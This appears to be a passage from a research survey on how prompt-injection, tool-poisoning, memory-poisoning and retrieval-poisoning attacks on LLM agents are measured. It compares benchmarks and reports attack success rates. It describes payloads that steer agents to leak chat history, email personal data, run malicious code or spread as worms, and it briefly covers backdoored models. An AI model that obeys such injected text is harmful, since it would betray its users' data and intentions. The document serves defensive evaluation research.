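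*InjecAgent*'s main success rate leaves out responses that break the required format, which greatly raised the rate for the weaker models of the time. Attacks on Llama 2 70B, a model from 2023, succeeded in 87 per cent of valid responses but only 39 per cent of all responses, because fewer than half were valid. The 87 per cent figure is a better guide to how readily the model followed injected instructions, but the 39 per cent figure is closer to what would have happened in a real agent, where a malformed tool call often does nothing.

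In AgentDojo, Debenedetti and colleagues put the payloads into placeholders in the simulated data that the agent has to fetch for its task. The first version had 629 combinations of user request and attacker goal, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (June 2026) reports over 900.

Debenedetti and colleagues chose fixed checks on the simulated environment over a judge model to decide whether an attack succeeded, because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too. An attack with several parts counts as a success only if the agent completes all of them. One payload contains instructions for a travel agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal details to somebody. In 2024, GPT-4o often did one of the two, but the recorded success rate was 0 per cent. A test that stopped at the first harmful tool call would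 have counted some of those runs as successes.

AgentDojo can also give the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary user request, with no injection, a control that single-call tests usually lack. If the agent fails at the goal even then, its failure to carry it out under attack is not evidence that it resisted the injection.

Agent Security Bench, by Zhang and colleagues, inserts an instruction into the user's request or a tool's response. The instruction is to use a particular tool supplied by the attacker, and the attack succeeds if the agent uses it. Another version plants a poisoned plan in the agent's memory, where the retrieval step has to find it, so that version also measures delivery.

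| Test | How the payload enters | Level of test | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| b3 | The tester inserts it into a written-out context | Reconstructed context | Matching text in seven applications, a matching tool call in three |
| InjecAgent | It fills a gap in a ready-made tool result | Reconstructed context | A call to the harmful tool, plus a second call for data theft |
| AgentDojo | It fills placeholders in a simulated environment | Simulated tools | A changed environment |
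| Agent Security Bench, direct | It follows the user's request | Pasted message, after which the agent runs | Use of the attacker's tool |
| Agent Security Bench, indirect | It follows a tool's response | Simulated tools | Use of the attacker's tool |

Scoring only the assistant's recommendations can make the weaker of two attacks look stronger. Wang and colleagues studied sellers who hide instructions in their product listings to steer a personal assistant, using GPT-5 as both the assistant and its simulated user. Two payloads told the assistant to promote the product. One also told it to offer help with setup, and the other told it to relate the product to what it knew about the user. In one of the three test environments, the assistant recommended the product in 98 per cent of runs with the offer of help and 93 per cent with the personal connection. But the simulated user accepted the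 recommendation in only 34 per cent of runs with the offer of help, compared with 80 per cent with the personal connection.

### Seeing the payload and having the tool

Test designers often ensure that the model will see the payload and have the tool the attacker needs.

In b3 and *InjecAgent*, the payload is in the context from the start, so the probability of delivery is 1. In AgentDojo, the probability is close to 1, but an agent that never calls the right tool never reads the payload. Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) warn in *RAISED*, a paper on training models to resist injected text, that a model which stops calling tools or gives up early can get a low attack success rate while failing at its job. A written-out context avoids this problem because every model reads the payload, whether or not it would have found it on its own.

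The drawback is that the score applies only to runs that have already got that far. In a side experiment, Wang and colleagues replayed recorded recommendations to the simulated user without running the assistant again. They kept only the 43 of 48 cases in which both attacks being compared had produced a usable recommendation, and they warn readers not to compare the acceptance rates with those from complete runs.

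When the attacker's goal is a tool call, Dhouib and colleagues explicitly assume that the agent has that tool, so no attack fails merely because the agent cannot carry it out. *InjecAgent* builds in the same assumption by showing the model only the tools that the user's request and the attack require. About 30 per cent of the attack instructions that GPT-4 drafted for *InjecAgent* lacked details that the harmful tool needed, such as the currency for a sale of bitcoin, and the researchers added them by hand.

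Agent Security Bench goes further by adding the attacker's own tool to the agent's tool list. Zhang and colleagues justify this by pointing to third-party platforms where an attacker could publish a malicious tool. But their indirect attack then requires both an injected string in one tool's response and the attacker's tool, which the agent's developer must already have installed. An agent without the attacker's tool would score zero, even if its model readily followed injected text.

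The assumption is reasonable for comparing models, because a call that fails for lack of a tool doesn't show whether the model was willing to make it. But when the test is used to judge an agent, the assumption hides one of the simplest defences, which is to remove tools the task doesn't need. Debenedetti and colleagues tested a filter that makes the model choose its tools before it reads any untrusted data. An agent that has to summarise emails can then keep the tool for reading mail and lose the one for sending it. With GPT-4o, the filter cut the attack success rate from roughly half to 7.5 per cent. A prompt-level test that always lists the sending tool would not measure this effect.

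This assumption is easier to correct for than guaranteed delivery, because a developer can usually read from the agent's configuration whether it can send mail, but can't easily know how often a planted email will turn up in a search. The filter has limits. In 17 per cent of AgentDojo's tests, the tools for the user's task were enough to carry out the attack. Debenedetti and colleagues also point out that if a user gives an agent several tasks in one session, an attacker could instruct it to wait for a task that makes the right tool available.

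Results from October 2026 show how far two of these benchmarks can disagree about the same models. Dhouib and colleagues tested two small open models without any added defence:

| Model | Attack success, InjecAgent | Attack success, AgentDojo | Ordinary tasks solved, AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 1.0% | 39.5% | 84.5% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 26.7% | 11.7% | 48.5% |

Gemma looks far safer than Nemotron on ready-made tool results but far more vulnerable in the simulated environment. This may be partly because Gemma is more competent. Nemotron solves only about half of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, so it probably also fails at some of the attacks it attempts, whereas Gemma can complete those it attempts. That would be a real case of the model that is harder to hijack doing more harm.

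The two benchmarks also use different tasks and attack texts, and wording alone can greatly change how often an attack succeeds. When Debenedetti and colleagues tried several wordings on GPT-4o in AgentDojo, the one from *InjecAgent* succeeded in 6 per cent of tests and their own in 58 per cent. Standard wordings are also easy to filter. *InjecAgent*'s harder setting puts the same forceful opening before every attack, and a detector called PromptGuard 2 cut Nemotron's rate in that setting from 33.7 to 0.2 per cent. Without the opening, the detector only cut it from 26.7 to 24.7 per cent. The reversal between Gemma and Nemotron therefore can't be attributed to the level of the test alone.

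## Which attacks on tools and knowledge cannot be reduced to text in the prompt?

A tester who writes a payload into the context assumes that the attack acts only through the context, which is true of many attacks on tools and document stores. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) classifies injected instructions by how attackers construct them, and describes poisoned tools and memories as "new channels carrying familiar constructions". But this classification covers only text, and some attacks on tools involve no text that the model reads.

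An attack can be reduced to text in the prompt if a tester can write one context in which the model's next output shows whether the attack works on the model.

| Attack | Reducible? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A tool result or retrieved document that contains instructions | Yes | The text contains everything the attacker controls |
| A poisoned tool description | With care | It stays in the context throughout the task, and its effect can change along the way |
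| False facts without any instruction | With care | The model has nothing to obey, so the test has to measure belief |
| A tool whose own code steals or alters files | No | The code does its damage outside the model |
| A tampered retriever or index | No | The attack lies in the choice of texts, not in their wording |
| A backdoor in the model's weights | No | The attack is in the model, not in its input |
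| Text that the agent stores and acts on in a later session | No | Planting and harm happen in different contexts |

The outsider's email about the budget belongs in the first row. Once the email is in the context, the attacker does nothing more, and the email can cause harm only through what the model writes.

### Poisoned tool descriptions

A tool's description explains to the model what the tool does and when to call it. The description is in the context before the agent reads the user's request and stays there at every step. A stranger may have written it, because many agents load outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard.

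One threat snapshot from Bazinska and colleagues covers a poisoned tool description. A user with a weather tool installed asks for the weekend forecast in Rome, and the attacker wants the model to copy the whole chat history into a "notes" field when it calls the tool. The score is the share of the history that ends up in that field. This tests one moment well, but a description can also contain an instruction that applies only after a later event in the task.

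In *SEAL*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a description of this kind. They disguised a malicious tool as a translation utility whose description told the agent to call it whenever retrieved text contained a certain corrupted string. They varied the round in which the string appeared in a 20-round task, ran each version 20 times, and counted how often the agent called the tool in the round after the string appeared. Qwen-2.5-72B called the tool in some of the early rounds but almost never later. The smaller Qwen-2.5-7B ignored the instruction from the start.

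The instruction still worked, however, when Zhou and colleagues started the model's reasoning with the words "Given the corrupted text". Qwen-2.5-7B then called the malicious tool at least about 90 per cent of the time at every round. They conclude that the attack fades because the model stops mentioning the trigger condition in its reasoning as the context grows. They then used an automated search to find trigger texts that make the model mention it. Their seven further scenarios had 52 points at which the trigger could appear. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the plain description worked at 4 of these points and the optimised text at 39.

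A test at a single early step could overstate the danger of the plain description, and it could not show that the optimised one keeps working. But Zhou and colleagues go too far in presenting the plain description's fading effect as a general weakness of simple tool poisoning, because on Llama-3.1-8B that description already worked at 38 of the 52 points.

Each of their measurements concerns a single decision in a known context, so a tester could study the same effect with written-out contexts, by taking snapshots at many depths and reporting the worst result as well as the average. In their paper, "persistent" means lasting through one task, and a description lasts that long just by staying in the context.

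### False facts without instructions

A planted falsehood can do harm while the agent carries out the user's request, whereas a planted instruction makes the agent do something the user didn't ask for. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shop owner who asks an assistant to remove a discontinued product. The assistant looks up the product's number in its saved information, finds one that the attacker supplied, and deletes the wrong product. Because the assistant called the right tool, a scoring function that checks only for unexpected tool calls would report no attack.

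Li and colleagues tested seven models on both planted instructions and false facts. In one setting, the malicious text stayed in the conversation while the user moved on to a new request. GPT-5.4 never carried out the planted instructions, but it acted on the false facts in 51 per cent of cases. Qwen3.5-Flash carried out the instructions in 13 per cent of cases and acted on the false facts in 80 per cent. DeepSeek-R1 was more susceptible to the instructions (74 per cent) than to the false facts (45 per cent). A model's score on one kind of attack is therefore a poor predictor of its score on the other.

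A scoring function that tests for belief has to check the content of the agent's action. Li and colleagues check which tools the agent called and whether details such as account numbers and addresses match the attacker's values.

The context also has to include any information contradicting the falsehood that the model would normally receive. A real document store may hold the correct product number as well as the false one. If the tester supplies only the false number, nothing in the context contradicts it, and the test will probably overstate the danger.

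The effect of an attack also depends on what the user asks. Pulipaka and colleagues gave assistants false memories about their users. GPT-5.4's answers reflected the false memory in 42 per cent of cases when a later conversation touched on the same subject, and never when it was about something else. A tester who writes only closely related requests will therefore measure something near the worst case.

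### Tools whose code does the damage

*MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studies tools with malicious code. Such an attack works only if a user installs the tool, an agent chooses it for a task, and the code does something harmful when it runs. The paper describes 13 harmful behaviors, including searching for passwords, deleting the agent's memory and encrypting its document store. The code can do all this because it runs with the agent's access to the user's files.

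A malicious weather tool could copy the user's passwords to a remote server and then return a correct forecast. If its description and result matched those of an honest tool word for word, the model's context would be identical with either tool, and so would its behavior. A prompt-level test would give both tools the same score, which would accurately measure the model but wouldn't help anyone judge the tool.

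This design is realistic for an attacker because users have little reason to remove a tool that does its advertised job. Hu and colleagues built 5,727 examples by adding malicious functions to real tools.

The usual formula for harm doesn't apply to these attacks, because there is no payload to deliver and no hijack. The model only chooses the tool and decides what information to pass to it. Prompt-level tests can measure both. What the model passes matters because a tool normally receives the user's request only if the model includes it in the call. To find out what the tool's code does, testers have to inspect it or run it in a sealed environment and watch the files and network traffic. Inspection is unreliable so far. The scanners Hu and colleagues tried missed many malicious tools and flagged many harmless ones.

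One of the 13 behaviors is inserting false records into the agent's memory or document store. The attack starts in code, but the model later reads the false records as text, so a tester can use a prompt to reproduce their effect on the model, but not to reproduce the break-in.

### Tampered retrievers and backdoored models

An attacker who controls a retriever or its index can mislead a model without writing anything false. Suppose a company keeps both its current travel policy and an expired one, and the attacker alters the index so that searches return only the expired version, which is a genuine company document. A tester could put the expired policy in the prompt and confirm that the model follows it, but that would show only that the model relies on the documents it receives. The attack is in what the index returns and withholds across many requests, so the tester has to examine the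 running retriever.

Even when no one has tampered with it, the software that stores and retrieves an agent's memories can determine whether an attack has any effect. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) compared five such systems. In one banking run, one of them, Graphiti, stored the payload word for word, but its search returned extracted facts that did not include it.

A backdoor is a behavior that an attacker trains into a model so that it appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. A prompt containing the trigger would expose the backdoor in the model's output, but the tester doesn't know the trigger, and a copy of the model without the backdoor would respond normally even to the right one. Running the whole agent doesn't help either, because the agent behaves normally unless it encounters the trigger.

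### Attacks that wait for a later session

Many agents save notes at the end of a session and load some of them into later sessions. An attacker can use these notes to delay the harm until well after the agent reads the payload. Under Li and colleagues' definition, an attack counts only if the agent does no harm while handling the request that exposed it to the payload, but does harm while handling a later one. A test that covers only the exposing request would therefore record every successful attack of this kind as a failure.

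Li and colleagues also tested the same cases as ordinary attacks that had to work immediately. Averaged over the seven models, planted instructions succeeded in 9 per cent of immediate attacks and 32 per cent of attacks through memory. For false facts, the rates were 14 and 41 per cent. Part of the gap may come from wording, because they used a different template for each kind of stored material.

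The delay can also change which model looks safer. In the immediate test, Gemini 3.1 Pro followed planted instructions 6 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 18 per cent of the time. When the instructions had entered the agent's reusable skills, which are saved procedures for common tasks, the rates were 93 per cent for Gemini and 57 per cent for DeepSeek.

Even a test with a second session can stop too soon. When Qwen3.5-Plus had saved a planted instruction to memory but had not yet acted on it, Li and colleagues gave the agent another suitable request in a new session. Counting both chances, the share of saved instructions that led to harm rose from 41 to 86 per cent, with no further action by the attacker.

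Yang and colleagues followed payloads for longer, joining AgentDojo tasks into sequences of 3 to 35 sessions. They added one payload to a tool result in the first session and let the agent continue working. With simple payloads, the attack succeeded more often in the first session than in the average later one, for all five memory systems. With payloads optimised for lasting effect, the order reversed for all five. With Graphiti, the optimised attack succeeded immediately in 4 per cent of runs, but at least once later in 30 per cent. A single-session test can therefore overestimate or underestimate an attack's success, depending on what the attacker designed the payload to do.

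### What one model call can show of a longer attack

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) divides prompt-based attacks into seven stages, adapting a scheme that security analysts use for conventional intrusions. An attack can skip or combine stages. A single model call can provide some evidence about most stages, but usually only about what the model tries to do.

| Stage | What one model call can show | What needs a running system |
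|---|---|---|
| Initial access: the payload enters the context | Nothing, because the tester puts it there | Whether the payload gets in |
| Privilege escalation: the model does something its training or instructions forbid | Whether the model complies | Whether other safeguards step in |
| Reconnaissance: the payload makes the model look for useful files and tools | Whether the model reports what is in its context | What it finds over several steps |
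| Persistence: the payload survives beyond one call | Whether the model asks to save it | Whether the system stores it and brings it back |
| Command and control: the agent keeps fetching new orders from the attacker | Whether the model tries to fetch the first order | What the later orders are and whether the agent follows them |
| Lateral movement: the attack spreads to other agents, users or programs | Whether the model copies the payload into a message | Whether the next agent reads and obeys it |
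| Actions on objective: the attacker gets the intended result | Whether the model requests the harmful action | Whether the action works |

Brodt and colleagues apply the scheme to 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. Many of these are researchers' demonstrations against real products, not crimes.

| Stages in the attack | Studies and incidents |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 11 |
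| 4 | 13 |
| 5 | 9 |
| 6 or 7 | 0 |

That makes 22 attacks with at least four stages, although the paper's abstract gives the number as 21 or more. None of the three attacks from 2023 had more than three stages. The definition covers only attacks that begin with a prompt, so these figures don't measure how common tools with malicious code are.

Single calls can still be useful for some of the 22 attacks out of 36. EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, has four stages in this scheme, but its persistence stage is an email waiting in a mailbox until a search finds it, so a tester can write out the resulting context. By the paper's entries for individual attacks, 17 involve persistence, and in nine of those the payload waits in stored material in the same way. Six others plant something that returns in later sessions without any search, which is much harder to represent in one context.

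Command-and-control attacks are even harder to reduce to text in the prompt. In an October 2024 demonstration, researchers planted a memory that made ChatGPT repeatedly fetch new commands from a page the attacker could edit. A tester can't write out those commands in advance because the attacker may not have decided on them yet. Only two of the 36 attacks worked this way.

### Can a chain of single calls cover persistence?

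Prompt-level tests can arguably still cover a delayed attack, because the attack consists of separate model calls, each with its own context. Bazinska and colleagues make this argument for multi-step attacks, and it extends to memory. One snapshot would test whether the model saves the planted text, and another would test what it does when the text reappears in its context.

The reply is correct in principle, but the second snapshot has to start from what the first one produced rather than assume the first one succeeded. This makes a large difference for memory. When Pulipaka and colleagues placed false memories in the store and the agent retrieved them for a related task, the agent acted on them in 60 to 89 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Over the whole path from malicious document to harmful action, the range was 3 to 66 per cent.

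Research on memory attacks has often not tested whether an attacker can get malicious text written into memory. According to *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), much earlier work gave the attacker direct access to the memory store or the agent. *MemPoison* (2026) adds that such attacks fail against systems that select what to store.

A sound chain therefore needs the memory that the agent's own software wrote, because that software may reword the payload, keep a fragment of it or drop it. In the tests of Yang and colleagues, four of the memory systems almost always kept some version of a simple payload, while Mem0, which uses a language model to extract facts from each session, did so in 61 per cent of runs. Pulipaka and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 64 per cent of one set of false memories when it managed its own memory, but only 14 per cent were stored when a separate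 program decided what to keep. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) also reports that agents designed to save and retrieve memories more aggressively are easier to exploit.

The tester then has to give the next call that memory exactly as the system would load it, along with everything else the system would load. If the tester tidies the wording or restores a missing detail, the second snapshot tests a different attack.

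When a chain meets these conditions, its end-to-end rate can be found by multiplying the rates of its steps. In Li and colleagues' false-fact attacks on memory and skills, the agent saved the false information in 68 per cent of runs, and 73 per cent of those runs ended in harm. Multiplying the two gives an end-to-end rate of 50 per cent, because the second figure comes only from runs that passed the first step.

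Longer chains have to include everything else that accumulates in memory. When an agent acts on a planted instruction, it may save a record of doing so, and that record can pass the instruction on to later sessions. With the optimised payloads of Yang and colleagues, such later copies were present in 37 to 63 per cent of the sessions that retrieved any poisoned memory, depending on the memory system. Harmless memories can also affect whether an attack succeeds. In sequences that mixed tasks from different domains, the attack on an agent using the Letta memory system succeeded in about 15 per cent of later tasks when memory started out empty, and in none when it already held around 50 sessions of ordinary conversation.

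A chain that reproduces all this still takes less work than a full-system test in one respect, because the tester can still simulate the tools and the outside world. But the tester has to run the agent's real memory system, from a realistic starting state, through every session the attack is supposed to last.

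## Would the poisoned text have reached the model at all?

A prompt-level test begins after the search has returned the planted document. In a real attack, the outsider's budget email competes with every other message in the employee's mailbox, and the assistant reads only the few that rank highest. A tester who skips the search needs to know how often the planted email would rank high enough to be read, and whether text that ranks that high affects the model the same way as the text pasted into the test.

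### How a planted document gets into the results

Most of these systems rank stored documents by how close their vectors are to the query's. An embedding model produces the vectors, and the usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. Leaving ties aside, a planted document p gets into the top K results for a query q if

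similarity(q, p) > similarity(q, the K-th best genuine document)

Suppose the assistant reads five emails per search, and the fifth-best genuine message about the budget scores 0.74. A planted email will reach the model if it scores 0.76 but not if it scores 0.70. The attacker controls only the planted email's score. The score it has to beat depends on the genuine mail and changes with every query.

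Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, call the right-hand side the level of corpus competition. They measured delivery on 11 standard collections for testing search systems, ranging from 26,000 to 8.8 million documents. For each of 100 queries per collection, they planted one document telling the model to ignore everything else and answer "Yes", then checked whether it ranked in the top five. In its plain form, the document never did so in any collection.

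They then used an automated search to tune a fragment of about ten tokens (words or pieces of words) to bring the document closer to the expected query, and put it in front of the same text. On average, the planted document now reached the top five for 94 per cent of queries. The rate was at least 97 per cent in eight of the collections, and 88, 78 and 74 per cent in the other three. Shorter fragments did worse, averaging 63 per cent with five tokens and 28 per cent with three.

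The size of a collection made no visible difference to whether the attack succeeded, but competition from genuine documents that closely matched the query did. In NFCorpus, a small medical collection, the fifth-best genuine document had an average similarity of about 0.64, and the attack always succeeded. In MS MARCO, a large collection of web passages, the average was 0.75 for queries where the attack succeeded and 0.82 where it failed. A test mailbox with three messages about the budget will therefore overstate how often injected text reaches the model if the real mailbox has three hundred. A developer can measure the competition without planting anything, by running typical queries on the clean store and recording the score of the K-th result.

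### What "never" and "almost always" depend on

The plain text failed completely because it was unrelated to the users' questions. A false statement about the right subject can do much better. Chang and colleagues also planted single false passages, following the setup of *PoisonedRAG* by Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), and added nothing to help retrieval. These passages reached the top five for 56 per cent of questions in one collection, 46 per cent in another and 100 per cent in a third. It is therefore riskier to assume delivery for a generic malicious instruction than for a falsehood that answers the user's question.

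The high rates for tuned text assume an attacker who knows roughly what the user will ask and which embedding model the system uses. Rewording the query usually made little difference, though in a collection of papers on COVID-19 it cut the rate to about 44 per cent. Tuning the text on the wrong embedding model could matter far more. A fragment tuned on a small open model from the Qwen family worked for only 10 per cent of queries on OpenAI's model, while fragments tuned on OpenAI's model averaged 74 per cent across the models tested.

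In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how much of a query an attacker has to guess. They planted five documents per query and checked whether any reached the top ten results of a search that combines keyword matching with a simple measure of similarity. In a collection of scientific claims, documents that repeated the whole query always got in. For the 162 longer queries, documents with two randomly chosen words from the query (about a fifth of its significant words) got in 39.5 per cent of the time, and documents with four (about two fifths) got in 89.5 per cent of the time. An outsider who knows that the employee works on the second-quarter budget may not need to know much more.

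This seems to conflict with Chang and colleagues, who call repeating the query a weak method and found that it reached the top five only about 20 per cent of the time in one collection. But Sung and colleagues gave the attacker five documents instead of one and counted the top ten results rather than the top five. The length of the payload probably matters too, since a long instruction pulls the document's vector away from the question that precedes it. In the email tests by Chang and colleagues, repeating the question always got most payloads into the top five, but the longest one got there only 56 to 63 per cent of the time.

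### When the payload pushes its own document out

An attacker may also edit a document that the search already finds, such as a product listing. The poisoned text is then likely to reach the model, although the edit can make the search less likely to return the document.

*Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies sellers who alter their listings so that a shopping assistant will recommend them. The system retrieves ten products, then a language model (the reranker) sorts them again and passes the best five to the model that writes the recommendations. Earlier studies swapped the altered listing into a fixed set of results, which the paper calls "frozen context". It compares this method with putting the altered listing back into the store and running the whole system, for seven attacks and two kinds of search.

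When the original listing had ranked tenth, the first search dropped about a fifth of the altered versions. The losses were heaviest for fixed instructions telling the model to obey the seller, which survived only 59 per cent of the time on average. The added text was written for a language model, and it diluted the product description that the first search relied on. In the frozen context, these instructions had been the strongest of the seven attacks at the reranking stage, moving the listing from tenth place to about fourth. A tester who compared the attacks in the frozen context would therefore have rated as strongest one of the attacks most likely to be dropped in the full system.

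The reranker processes the payload before the final model does, and the payload can cause it to move the listing up. With the first search still frozen, adding a reranker that sorted all ten listings raised the attacks' success rate by an average of 16.5 percentage points. Cutting the list to five then lowered it by 4.6 points. In such a system, delivery to the final model depends partly on whether the payload has already hijacked the reranker, so delivery and hijack are hard to treat as separate factors.

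Over the whole system, attacks that used meaningless strings of tokens succeeded less than 2 per cent of the time, and the success rate of the attacks that still worked fell by an average of 13.8 per cent. Yin and colleagues conclude that the older protocol substantially overstates the danger. That is fair for these attacks, which their designers optimised for the final model and not for the search, but it applies less to an attacker who optimises for both.

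### The same attack, assumed and retrieved

Chang and colleagues then compared the two kinds of test on working agents. They used real emails from Enron, the collapsed energy company whose mail became public, and had a language model write ten questions that one employee might ask about them. For each question, they planted one malicious email. The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o or the smaller GPT-4o-mini and had tools for searching and sending mail, listing contacts and running code.

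In the baseline, they assumed that the malicious text was already in the context, as a prompt-level test does. In the other three conditions, the agent had to find the email containing the malicious text, which was preceded by the user's question, a tuned fragment, or both. The rates below are percentages, given as the mean and standard deviation across five repetitions.

| Attack and model | Assumed in context | Retrieved, with question | Retrieved, with tuned fragment | Retrieved, with both |
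|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run malicious code, one agent, GPT-4o-mini | 4 ± 5 | 18 ± 8 | 26 ± 9 | 22 ± 4 |
| Run malicious code, several agents, GPT-4o | 58 ± 18 | 56 ± 5 | 72 ± 16 | 80 ± 7 |
| Run malicious code, several agents, GPT-4o-mini | 54 ± 23 | 56 ± 21 | 42 ± 8 | 36 ± 9 |
| Copy the attack into outgoing mail (a "worm"), one agent, GPT-4o-mini | 83 ± 13 | 46 ± 10 | 46 ± 11 | 64 ± 11 |
| Send an email to all contacts, one agent, GPT-4o-mini | 47 ± 19 | 64 ± 13 | 58 ± 18 | 84 ± 5 |

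Testing with assumed text can produce a score that is too low or too high. For code execution by a single GPT-4o-mini agent, the score was 4 per cent with the assumed text and up to 26 per cent with the retrieved text. For the worm, it was 83 per cent with the assumed text and between 46 and 64 per cent with the retrieved text. Lowering every prompt-level score to allow for failed retrieval would have made the code-execution error worse.

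The rise from 4 to 26 per cent and the fall from 83 to 46 are large compared with the spread between repetitions. The rise from 58 to 80 per cent for GPT-4o in the multi-agent system is less certain, because the baseline alone has a standard deviation of 18 points. The repetitions all use the same ten questions and mailbox, so the spread doesn't show how much the results would change for another employee.

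Both models date from 2024, and current ones may react quite differently to these texts, so the exact rates are mostly of historical interest. The newer studies by Yin and colleagues and by Sung and colleagues support measuring retrieval separately, but neither repeats the email experiment on a current model. The two ways of testing will probably still disagree on newer models, because the likely causes of the disagreement don't depend on a particular model.

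### Why the two tests disagreed

Failed delivery explains very little of the gap. For every attack in the table, emails with a tuned fragment always reached the agent's top five. If the chance of harm is delivery times hijack times completion, the columns for those emails should match the baseline. Delivery also can't explain any of the increases, since multiplying by a probability can't raise a rate.

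The one exception is the worm email with only the user's question in front, where incomplete delivery could explain most of the drop in success. That email reached GPT-4o-mini's top five 63 per cent of the time. Multiplying this by the baseline of 83 per cent predicts a success rate of 52 per cent, and the observed rate was 46, so a prompt-level score combined with a measured retrieval rate would have come fairly close. With the tuned fragment, the email was always delivered, so the same calculation predicts 83 per cent, but the observed rate was again 46.

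In that case, the text changed. The assumed version contained only the malicious instructions, while the retrieved version began with about ten tokens of near-gibberish, the user's question, or both. These additions are meant to influence the search, but the model reads them too. The question seems to have made GPT-4o more compliant. The attack that tries to force the answer "Yes" succeeded against GPT-4o 14 and 16 per cent of the time when the email contained the question, compared with 2 and 4 per cent when it did not.

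Chang and colleagues suggest that an agent is more likely to act on the instructions when the email is more similar to the question. That fits some of the GPT-4o results but not the GPT-4o-mini results. In the multi-agent system, GPT-4o-mini ran the code less often when the email had both additions than when it had only the question, even though the email with both was closer to the search query. The effect of the added text seems to depend on the model and the attack, and a tester probably can't predict it without running the text.

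The agents also changed the search. One of the ten questions was how many deal discrepancies occur each day and which types are most common. In the published logs, one agent shortened this to "deal discrepancies report", another searched for "deal discrepancies", and a third used the whole question. Each query can return different genuine emails around the planted one, in a different order. Because the backbone model writes the query, two models in the same agent with the same mailbox may have different delivery rates. A comparison between models can treat delivery as equal only if the models don't write the queries.

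### Would the exact documents have closed the gap?

For the single agents, pasting in the exact retrieved emails would probably have closed most of the gap. If the tester had recorded the agent's query and all five emails it returned, in order and with the added fragments intact, the context would have matched the real one, and so would the probabilities for the model's next output. On this reading, the baseline failed because the tester used a different text, not because the prompt-level method is flawed. But this is an inference from how such models work. The experiment didn't test the exact emails this way, so it can't show how much of the gap would remain.

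Recovering those emails also means running the search. This takes much less compute than running the whole agent, because a similarity search doesn't call the backbone model once the query exists. A tester could plant the email in a copy of the mailbox, collect the queries the agent writes for a range of realistic requests, and keep every set of search results. The share of sets that contain the planted email estimates how often it would reach the model. The sets also provide contexts for the prompt-level test, each used as often as it occurs, so a query that returns many genuine emails gets its proper weight.

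With several agents, there is no single context to paste the poisoned text into. In the attack on GPT-4o, one agent retrieved the email and a coordinating agent then asked others to write and run the script. Chang and colleagues think this division of work is why GPT-4o ran the code in up to 80 per cent of runs, compared with only 2 to 4 per cent as a single agent. The agent that runs the code receives a request from another agent, but not the email or the user's question. Pasting the exact emails into the first agent's context would test whether it passes the instruction on. The second agent would need a separate test, using the message the first one actually wrote.

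### Measuring retrieval and its effects separately

Researchers were separating these stages before the agents in these experiments existed. In 2024, Zou and colleagues set two conditions for an attack that makes a question-answering system give a false answer. The retrieval condition is that the planted passage is among the top K passages retrieved for the target question. The generation condition is that the passage leads the model to the false answer, which they checked by giving the model the question with only that passage as context. This check is a prompt-level test, and they used it as one step in designing the attack, not as a substitute for the full attack.

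Their comparisons show that an attack must both get its text retrieved and make the model give the attacker's answer. Passages that only repeated the question filled the top five results every time, but the model gave the attacker's answer to only 3 per cent of the questions. Strings optimised only to force the answer never reached the top five and succeeded 2 per cent of the time. Passages built to do both succeeded 97 per cent of the time, in a store of about 2.7 million texts.

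Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) added a further stage with AgentPoison, an attack on agents that look up past examples before they act. The attacker plants a few bad examples, which the agent retrieves when a special phrase appears in the user's request. This is a demanding assumption, since the attacker has to get the phrase into the request as well as the examples into the store. Chen and colleagues report three rates:

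- retrieval, the share of trials in which every retrieved example is poisoned, which averaged 81.2 per cent;
- action, the share of successful retrievals after which the agent chooses the attacker's action, such as a sudden stop by a driving agent, which averaged 59.4 per cent;
- final effect, the share of all trials that end in the intended harm, such as a collision, which averaged 62.6 per cent.

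Multiplying the first two gives 48 per cent, so the harm occurred more often than the earlier stages seem to allow. The strict definition of retrieval may partly explain this. A trial counts as a failed retrieval if even one genuine example appears among the poisoned ones, but it can still end in harm. The harm may also have other causes. In one test of an agent for health records, the attacker's action followed only 7.7 per cent of successful retrievals, yet the final effect occurred in 68.9 per cent of trials. That agent got only about a third of its tasks right even without an attack. Chen and colleagues give no rate of final effect for runs without an attack, so we can't tell how much of the 68.9 per cent was ordinary failure.

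Even so, three imperfect rates are more informative than one combined rate. Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*, tested a chatbot that reads three passages per question from a store of 500 documents. Their attacks included poisoned documents and malicious requests from the user. They measured successful attacks, false alarms and answer quality, but not retrieval. They define the detection rate as 100 per cent minus the attack success rate, so the chatbot has a detection rate of 28.6 per cent even with every defence switched off. A poisoned document that the search missed would also count as a detection.

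### How many of the retrieved documents are poisoned

So far, delivery has meant only whether the poisoned text reaches the model, but the text's effect also depends on what else the search returns. Zou and colleagues planted five false passages for each question in a system that gives the model five passages per question, so nearly everything the model read was false. Chang and colleagues later used the same setup but planted only one false passage per question. The results below are for Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023.

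| Question set | Five planted: share of the top five that is poisoned | Five planted: attack success | One planted: reaches the top five | One planted: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 96% | 97% | 99% | 58% |
| HotpotQA | 100% | 98% | 100% | 64% |
| MS MARCO | 89% | 96% | 97% | 61% |

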